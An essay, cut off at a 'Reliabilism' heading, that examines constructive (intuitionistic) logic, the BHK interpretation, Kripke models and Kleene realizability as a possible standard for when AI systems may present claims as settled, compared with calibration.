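# Constructive logic as a standard for what AI systems may assert

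## What does constructive logic require of someone who asserts something?

In constructive logic, also called intuitionistic logic, a speaker may assert a statement only if they have a proof of it or a method that is sure to produce one. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer developed the ideas behind it from 1907 onwards, and his student Arend Heyting formalized it and explained its logical words around 1930. Its best-known difference from ordinary (classical) logic is that it leaves out the law of excluded middle, by which "p or not p" holds for every proposition p. Computer scientists value constructive logic because a constructive proof that something exists also contains a way of finding it.

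Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce confident sentences whether or not anything supports them. In 2025 and 2026 several researchers proposed applying a constructive rule to this output, under which no claim is presented as settled unless it comes with a proof or something comparable. The main rival standard is calibration, under which a system's stated confidence should match how often it is right. Brouwer and Heyting devised the constructive rule for human mathematicians, and what it requires is clearest in mathematics.

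### Propositions and assertions

A proposition is a content, and asserting it is something a person does with it. C. S. Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, observed that people can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about the same proposition without changing it. Gottlob Frege made a similar observation about parts of sentences. Someone who asserts "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining, although those words occur in the sentence.

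Heyting distinguished a proposition from its assertion by requiring a proof for the assertion. In a lecture at Königsberg in September 1930, he used the example that Euler's constant C is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* (2008), Heyting held that this proposition expresses an expectation that one could find two integers *a* and *b* with C = *a*/*b*. He preferred the word "intention", which he borrowed from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how consciousness directs itself at objects. To assert the proposition is to report that the expectation has been fulfilled: "The affirmation of a proposition means the fulfillment of an intention." Anyone can therefore understand the proposition about C without being entitled to affirm it, which requires having the two integers or a method that yields them. In another paper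 of 1930, Heyting shortened the condition to "It is known how to prove p", where proving means proving by construction.

Bentzen argues in *Propositions as intentions* that explaining propositions as intentions is circular, because it is hard to say which intention a given proof fulfils without already relying on the proposition. This objection does not undermine the rule for asserting, which does not depend on the phenomenology of intentions. In 1932 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov explained the same logic in terms of problems and their solutions, and he and Heyting came to regard the two explanations as equivalent. In Kolmogorov's version, a speaker who asserts p claims to have solved the problem that p poses.

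### Excluded middle and Brouwer's objection

Constructive logic omits two laws of classical logic. Excluded middle says that "p or not p" holds for every p. Double negation elimination allows a step from "it is not the case that not p" to p. As general laws, each can be derived from the other using the rest of constructive logic. Giving up double negation elimination limits proof by contradiction. A constructivist who derives an absurdity from p may conclude "not p", but one who derives an absurdity from "not p" has shown only that p cannot be refuted.

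Brouwer objected to the law of excluded middle in a 1908 paper on what he called the unreliability of the logical principles. If asserting a statement requires a construction, then asserting "p or not p" for every p requires a general method that, for any p, either proves p or shows that p leads to a contradiction, and nobody has such a method.

Computing the decimals of pi cannot settle whether the digit 7 occurs infinitely often. If the computed digits contain a billion 7s, there might be no more after them, and if the last million contain none, the next digit might be a 7. Only an argument about the whole expansion could settle the question. In constructive logic, a speaker who can neither prove that 7 occurs infinitely often nor derive a contradiction from assuming that it does has no grounds to assert "Either 7 occurs infinitely often or it does not." A classical mathematician asserts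 it anyway, on the ground that one side must be true.

Brouwer's own examples in 1908 closely resembled this one. He asked whether some digit occurs more often than any other in the decimals of pi, and whether the expansion contains infinitely many pairs of equal consecutive digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* notes that mathematicians have since solved some of the problems his examples rested on, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The argument still holds, because another open problem can replace any that is solved. Brouwer objected to the blanket guarantee, which he took to amount to the assumption that every mathematical problem has a solution.

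Brouwer also explained why the law of excluded middle seems so obvious: people learned it from finite cases, where it is correct, and extended it to infinite ones without justification. Anyone can check whether there is a 7 among the first thousand decimals of pi, so a speaker may assert "there is or there isn't" even before anyone has checked. In a 1951 lecture, Brouwer treated a question with a known decision procedure as if it had already been answered. This is a generous idealisation, since it lets a speaker assert "this number is prime or it is not" of a number so large that no existing computer could finish the obvious test. Anyone who turns the rule into a practical standard has to decide whether to keep this idealisation.

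A speaker can decline to assert excluded middle without denying it. Denying "p or not p" for some p would mean claiming both "not p" and "not not p", which is a contradiction, as Brouwer pointed out in the same paper. The open case is also not a third truth value beside true and false. In the constructive sense, "not p" means that p leads to a contradiction, whereas saying that nobody has yet proved p describes the state of research, which may change. Heyting advised that, in the open case, a speaker who does not wish to risk a retraction "should not state anything at all". In AI evaluation, this is called abstention, which means giving neither a positive nor a negative verdict.

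In *Disputation*, a dialogue in Heyting's 1956 book *Intuitionism*, a classical mathematician and an intuitionist discuss two definitions. Let *k* be the greatest prime such that *k* − 1 is also prime, or 1 if there is no such prime, and let *l* be the greatest prime such that *l* − 2 is also prime, or 1 if there is no such prime. It is easy to calculate that *k* = 3, but nobody had a method for calculating *l*, because nobody knew whether the pairs of primes that differ by 2 ever end. The classical mathematician argues that *l* has a definite value whether or not anyone knows it. If somebody proved on 1 January 1970 that the pairs never end, he asks, would *l* have been equal to 1 before that date? The intuitionist replies that an assertion affirms that somebody has carried out a construction, and that nobody had done so before that date. He calls any further question about the numbers themselves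 metaphysics.

This reply convinces few people who were not already convinced when it is offered as a theory of mathematical truth, but it is stronger as an account of when to assert something. The classical mathematician believes that *l* has a value but cannot name it any more than the intuitionist can. Their real disagreement is over whether that belief entitles anyone to assert sentences such as "*l* is 1 or *l* is a prime".

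### The BHK interpretation

The Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov (BHK) interpretation applies the general rule to each logical word. For each word, it defines what counts as a proof of a sentence built with that word, in terms of proofs of the sentence's parts.

- **And.** A proof of "p and q" consists of a proof of p and a proof of q. For "7 is prime and 8 is even", one checks that none of the numbers from 2 to 6 divides 7, and writes 8 as 2 × 4.
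- **Or.** A proof of "p or q" is a proof of one of the two, with a note of which one. For "91 is prime or 91 is composite", one gives 91 = 7 × 13 and points to the second half.
- **If–then.** A proof of "if p then q" is a construction that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. For "if a number is divisible by 8, it is divisible by 4", one rewrites 8*a* as 4 × 2*a*.
- **Not.** A proof of "not p" is a construction that turns any supposed proof of p into a proof of a contradiction. For "√2 is not rational", one takes a supposed fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms whose square is 2 and shows that *m* and *n* are both even.
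- **Every.** A proof that every *x* has a property is a construction that yields, for whichever *x* one picks, a proof that it has the property. For "every whole number has a prime above it", one takes any prime factor of *n*! + 1, which must be larger than *n*.
- **Some.** A proof that some *x* has a property consists of a particular *x* and a proof that it has the property. For "some prime lies between 90 and 100", one gives 97 and checks that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it.

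The object in the last clause is a witness, and the word also covers the chosen side of an "or" and the constructions behind the other clauses. In 1956 Heyting restated most of the clauses as conditions for asserting. For example, a speaker may assert "p or q" if and only if that speaker may assert at least one of the two. Proofs in the formal systems also yield witnesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mechanical procedure can convert a constructive proof of an "or" statement with no free variables into a proof of one side. A proof of a "some" statement with no free variables can likewise be converted into a proof of a particular instance.

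The clauses leave the word "construction" undefined. A. S. Troelstra and Dirk van Dalen, whose textbook gives the standard wording, pointed out that on a loose enough reading of the word, the clauses validate classical logic too. Constructivists rule this out by requiring that constructions be effective, meaning that a person can carry them out. Brouwer took constructions to be mental acts, which language only accompanied. Later logicians replaced the mental act with something public, such as a program (which Stephen Kleene called a realizer) or a term in a formal language that a computer can check. An AI standard needs a public version because nobody can inspect a private mental construction, let alone one attributed to a machine.

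Constructivists have disagreed about whether a speaker who has refuted p may assert "if p then q" for any q. Kolmogorov argued in 1925 that the speaker may not, because nobody can assert anything about the consequences of the impossible. By 1932 he had changed his mind and stipulated that showing a problem to be without content counts as solving it. Heyting argued in 1956 that a refutation of p can, "in a sense", count as a construction that leads from a proof of p to a proof of q, since p will never be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a construction "in a sense" is not a construction. The standard systems nevertheless allow this inference, so a speaker can make a conditional claim that is formally correct but gives a listener no information about q.

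### A proof without a witness

A textbook example shows what the rule excludes. The theorem is that there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* such that *a*^*b* is rational.

The classical proof starts from the irrationality of √2, which can be proved constructively. Let *c* = (√2)^√2. By excluded middle, *c* is either rational or irrational.

1. If *c* is rational, take *a* = √2 and *b* = √2. Both are irrational, and *a*^*b* is *c*, which is rational by assumption.
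2. If *c* is irrational, take *a* = *c* and *b* = √2. Both are again irrational, and *a*^*b* = ((√2)^√2)^√2 = (√2)^(√2 × √2) = (√2)^2 = 2, which is rational.

In either case the numbers exist, so the theorem holds. But a listener who asks for the two numbers gets no answer, because the proof gives two candidate pairs and no way to choose between them. It therefore fails the clause for "some", which requires a particular pair. The problem comes from the earlier "or" step, where the prover claimed that *c* is rational or irrational without a proof of either.

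The theorem also has a constructive proof. Take *a* = √2 and *b* = log₂ 9, the power to which one must raise 2 to get 9. Since √2 is 2^(1/2), *a*^*b* is the square root of 9, which is 3. And log₂ 9 is irrational, because if it were a fraction *m*/*n* of positive whole numbers, then 2^*m* would equal 9^*n*, and an even number would equal an odd one. Under the constructive rule, a mathematician who knows this proof may assert the theorem, but one who knows only the first argument may not, because the right to assert a true sentence depends on what proof the speaker has.

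### Calibration

A speaker is calibrated if, among the claims made with confidence *c*, a fraction *c* turn out to be right. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, 400 with 90 percent confidence and 600 with 60 percent. It is calibrated if about 360 answers in each group are right. If only 300 of the first group, or 75 percent, are right, the system is overconfident at that level. Calibration is tested over many claims, so no single answer passes or fails, whereas a constructive proof is judged on its own. Calibration also does not require grounds that anyone could inspect. A system could give 90 percent confidence to the claim that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in pi, without any proof, and still be calibrated at that level if 90 percent of the claims it rates that way are true.

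### Do language models assert anything?

Both standards are easiest to state for a speaker, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model is one. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that current models can assert. They argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have tuned for correctness may meet it but still fails the second, because a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. They illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. People keep track of its credibility, but nobody would call its readings assertions, because losing credibility does it no harm.

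Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the opposite view, that chatbots do make assertions, but don't quite adopt it. In its favour, they note that chatbots continue to exist partly because they are informative. Chatbots also shift between modes, and the common complaint that they "hallucinate" makes sense only if some of their output presents things as facts, unlike the stories they write on request. And chatbots defend, explain and retract what they say, as human asserters do. But Williams and Bayne also find the objections weighty, so they settle on "proto-assertion". They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day, and who has some of the capacities that assertion requires, but only in part. On this view, the failure that Butlin and Viebahn point to makes chatbots marginal asserters rather than non-asserters.

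Other writers doubt that the label matters. They ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that travellers learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari rejects this reply in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025). In the central cases, people pass on knowledge by taking the listener's purposes into account and trying to get things right for that listener. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that present models are incapable of it.

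Some chatbot output may still be an assertion by somebody else. When Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's rules for a discount, a Canadian ruling held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer. GZERO Media reported that the decision treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. In that case a company was responsible for the words, but Williams and Bayne point out that with a general-purpose chatbot it is much less clear who would be, because no person has composed or approved the particular sentence. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies therefore leaves nobody responsible for some of their speech.

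A standard for outputs doesn't need to settle whether chatbots can make assertions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbot outputs have meanings and can be true or false, without assuming that the chatbot performs a speech act. Once a sentence has a meaning, the BHK clauses fix what would count as a proof of it, and none of them refers to beliefs, sanctions or respect. If a program prints "some prime lies between 90 and 100", we can check whether it also supplied 97 and the four divisions that show 97 is prime. The result is the same whether the program is an asserter, a proto-asserter or just an instrument. "Assertion" can then cover any output that presents a claim as settled, whoever or whatever produced it. Developers can adopt a rule about such outputs much as a laboratory adopts a tolerance for its instruments. The philosophical dispute does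 bear on who is to blame when an output breaks the rule, though the tribunal in the Air Canada case answered that question without any theory of machine speech.

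## What can a speaker still say without the law of excluded middle?

A constructive speaker does not accept "p or not p" for every p, but can prove that no single instance of it is refutable. The proof is short and uses only the BHK clauses for "or" and "not".

### Why nobody can refute an instance of excluded middle

Suppose somebody claims to have refuted "p or not p" for some particular p.

1. Assume "not (p or not p)".
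2. Assume p as well.
3. Then "p or not p" follows, because a proof of one side proves the whole.
4. That contradicts line 1. So p leads to a contradiction, which is what "not p" means.
5. From "not p", "p or not p" follows again, this time by its other side.
6. That also contradicts line 1, and line 1 is now the only assumption still in force.
7. Therefore "not not (p or not p)".

Tennant (2003), in *Platonism and undecidability*, gives this derivation and points out that a classical logician would add one more step, using double negation elimination to get from "not not (p or not p)" to "p or not p". A constructivist does not accept that rule. Tennant also extends the result to show that claiming a counterexample to excluded middle exists is contradictory, but a constructivist still cannot conclude from this that every p satisfies the law.

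The derivation is also a construction. Suppose a machine could turn any proof of "p or not p" into a contradiction. Given a proof of p, we could label it "left side" and feed it to the machine to get a contradiction. This procedure is itself a refutation of p, so we could label it "right side" and feed it to the machine to get a contradiction without assuming anything about p. Therefore no such machine can exist, and we have shown this without learning whether p holds.

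A speaker can deny the law of excluded middle over an infinite domain without contradiction, although nobody can do so for any single case. This is because, for each *x* separately, constructive logic proves "not not (A(*x*) or not A(*x*))", but it does not prove "not not (for every *x*, A(*x*) or not A(*x*))". In 1928, Brouwer proved that not every real number is either rational or not rational. He used a theorem of his own theory of the continuum, that every function defined on the whole interval from 0 to 1 is continuous. If every real number were rational or not, one could define a function that is 1 at the rational numbers and 0 elsewhere, and that function would be discontinuous everywhere. Brouwer did not identify a particular number that was neither rational nor not rational, because the existence of such a number would be a contradiction.

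### Where the law survives

The law of excluded middle still holds for any question we have a method of deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a statement p decidable in a theory if the theory proves "p or not p", and stable if the theory proves "if not not p, then p". Every decidable statement is stable. Suppose that "p or not p" and "not not p" both hold. If p holds, there is nothing left to show. If "not p" holds, it contradicts "not not p", and the standard systems allow any conclusion from a contradiction, including p. Proof by contradiction is therefore still valid for questions we have a method of deciding.

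In arithmetic, a speaker can still assert many instances of the law. For any number *y*, trial division settles whether *y* and *y* + 2 are both prime, so a speaker may assert that every *y* either starts such a pair or does not. The same holds for "some number below *x* starts such a pair". If the question is settled for the numbers below *x*, one more check settles it for the numbers below *x* + 1, and the general statement follows by mathematical induction. But a search for a pair beyond *x* has no upper bound. It will find a pair if there is one, but otherwise it will never stop. A speaker who has only this search to go on is not entitled to assert that, for every *x*, either there is a pair beyond *x* or there is not.

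Negative statements are stable even without a decision method. Brouwer proved in 1923 that "not not not p" is equivalent to "not p". To show that the first implies the second, suppose "not not not p" holds. If p also held, nobody could refute it, so "not not p" would hold, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore "not p" holds.

### Growing states of information

Saul Kripke published a semantics in 1965 that shows how excluded middle can fail without any proposition having a strange truth value. Zenger (2026), in *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic*, describes it in terms of information. A state is a set of propositions for which there is support, and a proposition missing from the set is unsupported, not false. Some states are later than others, and a later state keeps everything in the earlier ones and may add to it. The logical words work as follows:

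- "p and q" holds at a state if both p and q hold there.
- "p or q" holds at a state if at least one of them holds there.
- "If p then q" holds at a state if, from that state on, q holds wherever p does.
- "Not p" holds at a state if p holds neither there nor at any later state.

So "or" depends only on what is available now, while "if" and "not" depend on everything that might still come in.

This example has three states. At the root, p is open. From there, the yes-branch leads to a state where somebody has established p, and the no-branch leads to a state after which nobody ever will.

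| Statement | Root | Yes-branch | No-branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | no | yes | no |
| not p | no | no | yes |
| p or not p | no | yes | yes |
| not not p | no | yes | no |
| not not (p or not p) | yes | yes | yes |

At the root, p does not hold because nobody has established it. "Not p" does not hold there either, because p holds later, on the yes-branch. So "p or not p" fails at the root. "Not not p" also fails, because it requires that "not p" hold at no state from the root on, and "not p" holds on the no-branch. But "not not (p or not p)" does hold at the root, because every state in the fork either satisfies "p or not p" or leads to one that does.

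Removing the no-branch leaves only the root and the yes-branch. The only change in the root column is that "not not p" now holds, because "not p" holds at neither state. But p still does not hold at the root, so a speaker cannot in general infer p from "not not p".

Kripke proved that a sentence is provable in intuitionistic logic if and only if it holds at every state of every model of this kind. The fork therefore shows that "p or not p" can't be derived from the constructive rules alone. For sentences built only from "and", "or", "if" and "not", a mechanical procedure always ends with either a proof or a finite model in which the sentence fails. No further information can arrive at the two ends of the fork, so classical logic is correct there, and for every sentence, either it or its negation holds.

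Zenger's example is P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The root represents current mathematical knowledge, with one later state where P = NP and another where P ≠ NP. Complexity theorists know that P = NP would imply NP = coNP, so the conditional "if P = NP, then NP = coNP" holds at the root even though neither equation does. Much of what people want to say about an open question has this form and does not require excluded middle.

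The picture is a limited guide for speakers, because someone at the root cannot see the tree, and drawing a branch on which P = NP does not show that anyone could reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turn to Heyting's Formalized Logic and Arithmetic* reports Michael Dummett's more general point that such models do not explain what the logical words mean. They are used to work out what follows from what, and some recent theories also use them as a framework for probabilities.

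### What "undetermined" can mean

In 1955 Brouwer listed the four situations a proposition can be in at a given moment:

1. Somebody has proved it.
2. Somebody has proved it absurd.
3. Nobody has done either, but an algorithm is known that will decide it.
4. Nobody has done either, and no such algorithm is known.

The idealisation in his 1951 lecture removes the third case, but a working system has reason to keep it. When an algorithm is known, the right response may be to run it or to say what resources that would take, and neither is possible for a question nobody knows how to decide.

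"Undetermined" describes a proposition that has neither a proof nor a refutation at a given date. Brouwer noted that an open proposition can move to one of the other cases, as when somebody finds a decision method. Van Atten and Sundholm (2015) point out in *L.E.J. Brouwer's 'Unreliability of the logical principles'* that Brouwer showed the same caution in 1908, when he wrote that excluded middle is "as yet not reliable" for infinite systems.

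In Kripke's models of constructive logic, any sentence built from p with the logical words remains true at all later states once it holds at one. "p is undetermined" can be true at one state and become false once p is proved or refuted, so no such sentence can express it. It is a comment on the state of research. An AI interface that labels a claim "Undetermined" would therefore need to attach a date and a body of evidence to the label.

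In 1927 Marcel Barzin and Alfred Errera argued that Brouwer's logic had a third truth value and was therefore inconsistent. The Russian logician Valerii Glivenko replied the next year with a formal proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Let *t* be the claim that p has the third value. If either p or "not p" is true, *t* is false, so "p or not p" implies "not *t*". Now assume *t*. Then "p or not p" would lead to a contradiction, which gives "not (p or not p)", but that is contradictory in intuitionistic logic. So *t* is false for every p. Kurt Gödel showed in 1932 that no finite number of truth values yields intuitionistic logic.

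An intuitionist cannot say that a question has no answer, in the sense that p is neither provable nor refutable. To show that p is unprovable, one must derive a contradiction from the assumption that there is a proof of p, and such a derivation is a proof of "not p". Showing that p is irrefutable likewise proves "not not p", which contradicts "not p". Brouwer wrote this argument down around 1907 or 1908 in a note he never published. In 1926 the Swiss mathematician Rolin Wavre applied it to numbers, writing that it would be useless to look for a number that is neither algebraic (the solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients) nor transcendental, since showing that it is not algebraic would show that it is transcendental.

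A constructive speaker can assert that no unsolvable mathematical problem exists, but has no grounds for asserting that every mathematical problem has a solution. *Epistemic truth and excluded middle* (Cozzo, 1998) separates these two claims, which are equivalent in classical logic. An intuitionist can prove the first, but nobody has proved the second, which David Hilbert held.

Under constructive logic, an AI system can sometimes prove "these axioms do not settle p", but it can never prove "nothing will ever settle p". The first claim concerns only what a fixed set of axioms can prove, and intuitionists do not equate proof in general with proof from any fixed set of axioms. Constructive logic is therefore compatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. For example, if constructive arithmetic is consistent, its axioms prove neither that it is consistent nor that it is inconsistent, and a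 speaker can say so without contradiction.

### Unknown truths and Williamson's defence

If truth consists in having a proof, every truth should be one that somebody could come to know. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published an argument that this modest principle has an absurd consequence. Suppose that p is true and that nobody ever knows it. By the principle, somebody could know the conjunction "p is true and nobody ever knows p". That person would know p. But what people know is true, so nobody would ever know p. This is a contradiction, so there is no truth that nobody ever knows. In classical logic, it follows that every truth is known by somebody at some time.

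Williamson's *Intuitionism disproved?* (1982) defends intuitionists against Fitch's argument, although Williamson did not share their view. The last step of the argument needs double negation elimination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) explains. Without it, an intuitionist can conclude only that "if p, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows p". To admit human ignorance, the intuitionist can say "not every truth is known". In constructive logic this is compatible with "there is no unknown truth", and Williamson later gave models in which both hold. Brouwer's theorem about the real numbers likewise denies a general statement without supplying an exception.

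Philip Percival objected in 1990 that the trouble returns in another form, because the intuitionist is still committed to "if nobody ever knows p, then not p". Cozzo's example of a statement that may be beyond checking is that there were strawberries in a certain Alpine wood on 25 June 1896. If nobody ever finds out whether there were, then nobody ever knows that there were, so there were none. But nobody ever knows that there were none either, so it is not the case that there were none. The intuitionist therefore has to reject as contradictory the supposition that nobody ever finds out, even though it looks like an ordinary fact.

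Under Williamson's strategy, the intuitionist can say "not every statement is decided" without saying that some statement is undecided. Jonathan Kvanvig complained in 1995 that nobody had explained why these reworded admissions should replace the plain ones. David DeVidi and Graham Solomon replied in 2001 that anyone who explains truth in terms of knowledge should expect these consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers do not think that intuitionistic logic alone solves the problem.

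The objection seems serious to me if constructivism is a theory of truth for ordinary facts, but much weaker if it is a rule for what one may assert.

Fitch's argument starts from the principle that every truth is knowable, but someone can require proof before assertion without accepting that principle. In 1930 Heyting considered a separate operator for "p is provable", which matters to anyone who thinks that propositions are true or false independently of what people do. If "p" and "p is provable" are kept separate, "p is unprovable" no longer amounts to "not p", and a speaker can allow that there may be a fact about the wood that nobody will ever recover. However, the argument against calling a question absolutely undecidable then no longer works for such facts. On either view, a speaker can still say "Nobody has established this so far".

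### Restating classical theorems in a weaker form

Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently showed how to translate classical theorems into constructive ones. Their translation replaces "A or B" with "not (not A and not B)", and "some *x* has the property" with "not every *x* lacks it". It puts a double negation in front of the simplest statements and leaves the other logical words unchanged. Classical logic proves a sentence if and only if constructive logic proves its translation, and the same holds for classical and constructive arithmetic.

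The old proof that some irrational numbers *a* and *b* make *a*^*b* rational gives no witness, so it fails as a proof of that theorem, but it does prove a weaker one. If "is rational" counts as a single unit, the clause for "some" turns the theorem into "not every pair of irrational numbers *a* and *b* makes *a*^*b* irrational". To prove this, suppose that every pair does. Since √2 is irrational, *c* = (√2)^√2 is then irrational, and so *c*^√2 must be irrational too. But *c*^√2 is 2, so the supposition is false. The argument never needs to claim that *c* is either rational or irrational.

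Gödel translated classical arithmetic into constructive arithmetic and concluded that the constructive system is "only apparently narrower." The translation also shows that if classical arithmetic contains a contradiction, so does constructive arithmetic. A speaker who switches to the constructive rules therefore gains witnesses for existence claims but no extra protection against inconsistency. Heyting answered that for an intuitionist the interpretation is what matters. Cozzo objects from the classical side that the translation does not preserve how people use the sentences. For example, it turns "p or not p" into an instance of the law of non-contradiction, which classical mathematicians treat as a different principle. The translation is also limited in analysis, where the translated form of countable choice, a standard axiom, is not a theorem of the intuitionistic theory.

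A constructive speaker can restate every theorem of classical arithmetic, but the restatement may leave out what the listener wanted. For example, someone who asks for two numbers may learn only that assuming no such numbers exist leads to a contradiction. In everyday English, a double negative also tends to sound like a plain assertion, so listeners can easily mistake the weaker claim for the stronger one. In 1908, Brouwer proposed marking the difference more openly by dividing the theorems that mathematicians regard as proved into those that are true and those that are only non-contradictory.

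One large class of statements needs no weakening. If classical arithmetic proves that for every *x* there is a *y*, and a mechanical check can confirm that *y* is right for *x*, then constructive arithmetic proves the same sentence, and some program computes a suitable *y* from each *x*. "Every whole number has a prime above it" is of this kind, so even a proof by contradiction would guarantee that a constructive proof exists. The guarantee does not hold without a mechanical check. For example, classical logic proves that there is a number equal to 1 if the digit 7 occurs infinitely often in pi and equal to 0 if it does not, but a speaker who cannot settle the question about pi cannot say which number it is.

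## Does a program that gives right answers count as a witness?

Realizability replaces the undefined "construction" in the BHK clauses with an exact notion, that of a computer program. Kleene's *On the interpretation of intuitionistic number theory* (1945) begins with the claim that some number has a property P. Constructivists had described such a claim as an "incomplete communication" of a more specific one, which would state that a particular number has P or that a particular method produces a number with P. A realizer is a number that encodes the missing information. Programs are finite texts, so we can number them, and a number can therefore stand for a program as well as for an ordinary witness.

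### Kleene's clauses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which a number realizes a statement of arithmetic:

- **Equations.** Every number realizes a true equation, and no number realizes a false one.
- **And.** A realizer of "p and q" is a pair (*f*, *g*) in which *f* realizes p and *g* realizes q.
- **Or.** A realizer of "p or q" is a pair (*f*, *g*) in which *f* is a label. If *f* is 0, *g* must realize p. If *f* is greater than 0, *g* must realize q.
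- **If–then.** A realizer of "if p then q" is a program that halts on every realizer of p and outputs a realizer of q.
- **Not.** If no number realizes p, every number realizes "not p". Otherwise none does.
- **Every.** A realizer of "every *n* has the property" is a program that halts on each *n* and outputs a realizer of the claim that *n* has it.
- **Some.** A realizer of "some *n* has the property" is a pair (*n*, *g*) in which *g* realizes the claim that *n* has it.

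"Every number is even or odd" means that for every *n*, either some *k* satisfies *n* = 2*k* or some *k* satisfies *n* = 2*k* + 1. One realizer is a program that divides *n* by 2, with quotient *k*, and outputs (0, (*k*, 0)) if the remainder is 0 and (1, (*k*, 0)) if the remainder is 1. On input 7, it outputs (1, (3, 0)). The 1 selects "odd" and the 3 is the witness. The last 0 realizes the equation 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, as any other number would. A realizer for "if *n* is divisible by 8, it is divisible by 4" takes a pair (*a*, 0), where *n* = 8*a*, and outputs (2*a*, 0).

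David Nelson proved in 1947 that every theorem of constructive arithmetic has a realizer. His proof finds realizers for the axioms and shows, for each rule of inference, how to build a realizer of the conclusion from realizers of the premises. This gives a method for turning a formal proof into a program. Troelstra, in *Kleene's Realizability*, points out that realizers keep only part of what a BHK proof contains: the witnesses for "some", the choices for "or", and computable ways of passing these along. A realizer need not contain anything to convince a reader that the witness is right.

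### No program answers every halting question

Let "*x* halts" mean that program number *x* eventually stops when given its own number as input. No number realizes the statement "for every program *x*, *x* halts or *x* does not halt". The proof is Alan Turing's argument about the halting problem, restated for realizers.

1. Suppose that *r* is a realizer. Then *r* is a program that stops on every *x* and outputs a pair (*f*, *g*).
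2. If *f* is 0, *g* realizes "*x* halts", so *x* does halt. If *f* is greater than 0, *g* realizes "*x* does not halt", so *x* does not halt. The label *f* is therefore always correct.
3. Write a program D that runs *r* on its input *x* and then does the opposite of what *f* indicates. If *f* is 0, D enters an endless loop. If *f* is greater than 0, D stops.
4. D has a number, *d*. Run D on *d*. If *f* is 0, D halts by step 2 and loops by step 3. If *f* is greater than 0, D does not halt by step 2 and stops by step 3.
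5. Both cases are contradictory, so *r* does not exist.

Every number then realizes the negation of the statement, by the clause for "not". So under this interpretation it is true that not every program either halts or does not halt, although classical logic refutes this. As with Brouwer's theorem about rational numbers, denying the general statement does not identify a particular program as an exception.

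### Every single question has a realizer

The result changes when we take statements one at a time. If p is any statement of arithmetic with no free variables, "p or not p" has a realizer. By classical logic, either some number *e* realizes p or no number does. If *e* realizes p, the pair (0, *e*) realizes "p or not p". If no number realizes p, every number realizes "not p", so the pair (1, 0) realizes "p or not p".

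For the question whether the digit 7 occurs infinitely often in pi, we can write down both candidates. Let *e* be the program that takes a number *n* and searches the decimals after the *n*th place until it finds a 7. If there are infinitely many 7s, this search always succeeds and (0, *e*) is a realizer. If there are only finitely many, (1, 0) is a realizer. A speaker who cannot settle the question has two pairs, one of which is right, but cannot tell which. The old proof about irrational powers left its listener in the same position. A classical reasoner who adopts realizability as a standard therefore gets excluded middle back for every individual statement, and loses it only for infinite families of statements. An intuitionist would not accept the first step of this argument, that either some number realizes p or none does.

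Realizability constrains procedures that must answer a whole family of questions, but it hardly constrains a single output. For any yes-or-no question, one program can always print "yes" and another can always print "no", and classically one of them is right. The same holds for any finite list of questions. If a benchmark for AI systems has 1,000 questions with definite answers, some table of 1,000 entries gets them all right, and a program that reads from that table fully meets the requirement. Even the halting theorem, which rules out a system that is right about whether every program halts, allows one that is right about all the programs anyone will ever submit.

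Existence claims are a partial exception. An output that realizes "some prime lies between 90 and 100" has to contain 97, which is harder to guess correctly than "yes", and a reader can check that 97 is prime.

### Realizers that nobody can recognise

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. The theorem only denies an equation for each choice of four numbers, so a program that reads the four numbers and always outputs 0 realizes it. Anyone could have described this program in the centuries before the theorem was proved, and it would already have been a realizer. Troelstra proves a general result: for any statement built without "or" and "some", we can read off from its form a number that realizes it if it is true. If the statement is false, nothing realizes it. A realizer for such a statement therefore carries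 no information, and knowing that a program is a realizer is as hard as knowing that the statement is true.

No program can test in general whether a number realizes a statement. For any program *m*, the number 0 realizes "*m* does not halt" if and only if *m* does not halt, so a universal tester could decide the halting problem by testing 0 against these statements. Running a supposed realizer doesn't help much either. Checking an "every" statement would require trying infinitely many inputs, and a program that has not stopped on one of them may still stop later.

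People who agree on what a program does can also disagree on whether it is a realizer. Markov's Principle is the claim that if a property is decidable and it is impossible for every number to lack it, some number has it. The obvious candidate for a realizer tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds such a number. But the argument that this search ends relies on Markov's Principle itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructive arithmetic does not prove the principle, and Brouwer rejected it. So someone who shares Brouwer's view can read every line of the program and still have no grounds for calling it a realizer.

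A reader can check a formal proof line by line, which sets it apart from a program that gives right answers. Nelson's theorem gives a way to turn such a proof into a realizer, but there is no general way to turn a realizer back into a proof.

### Reliabilism

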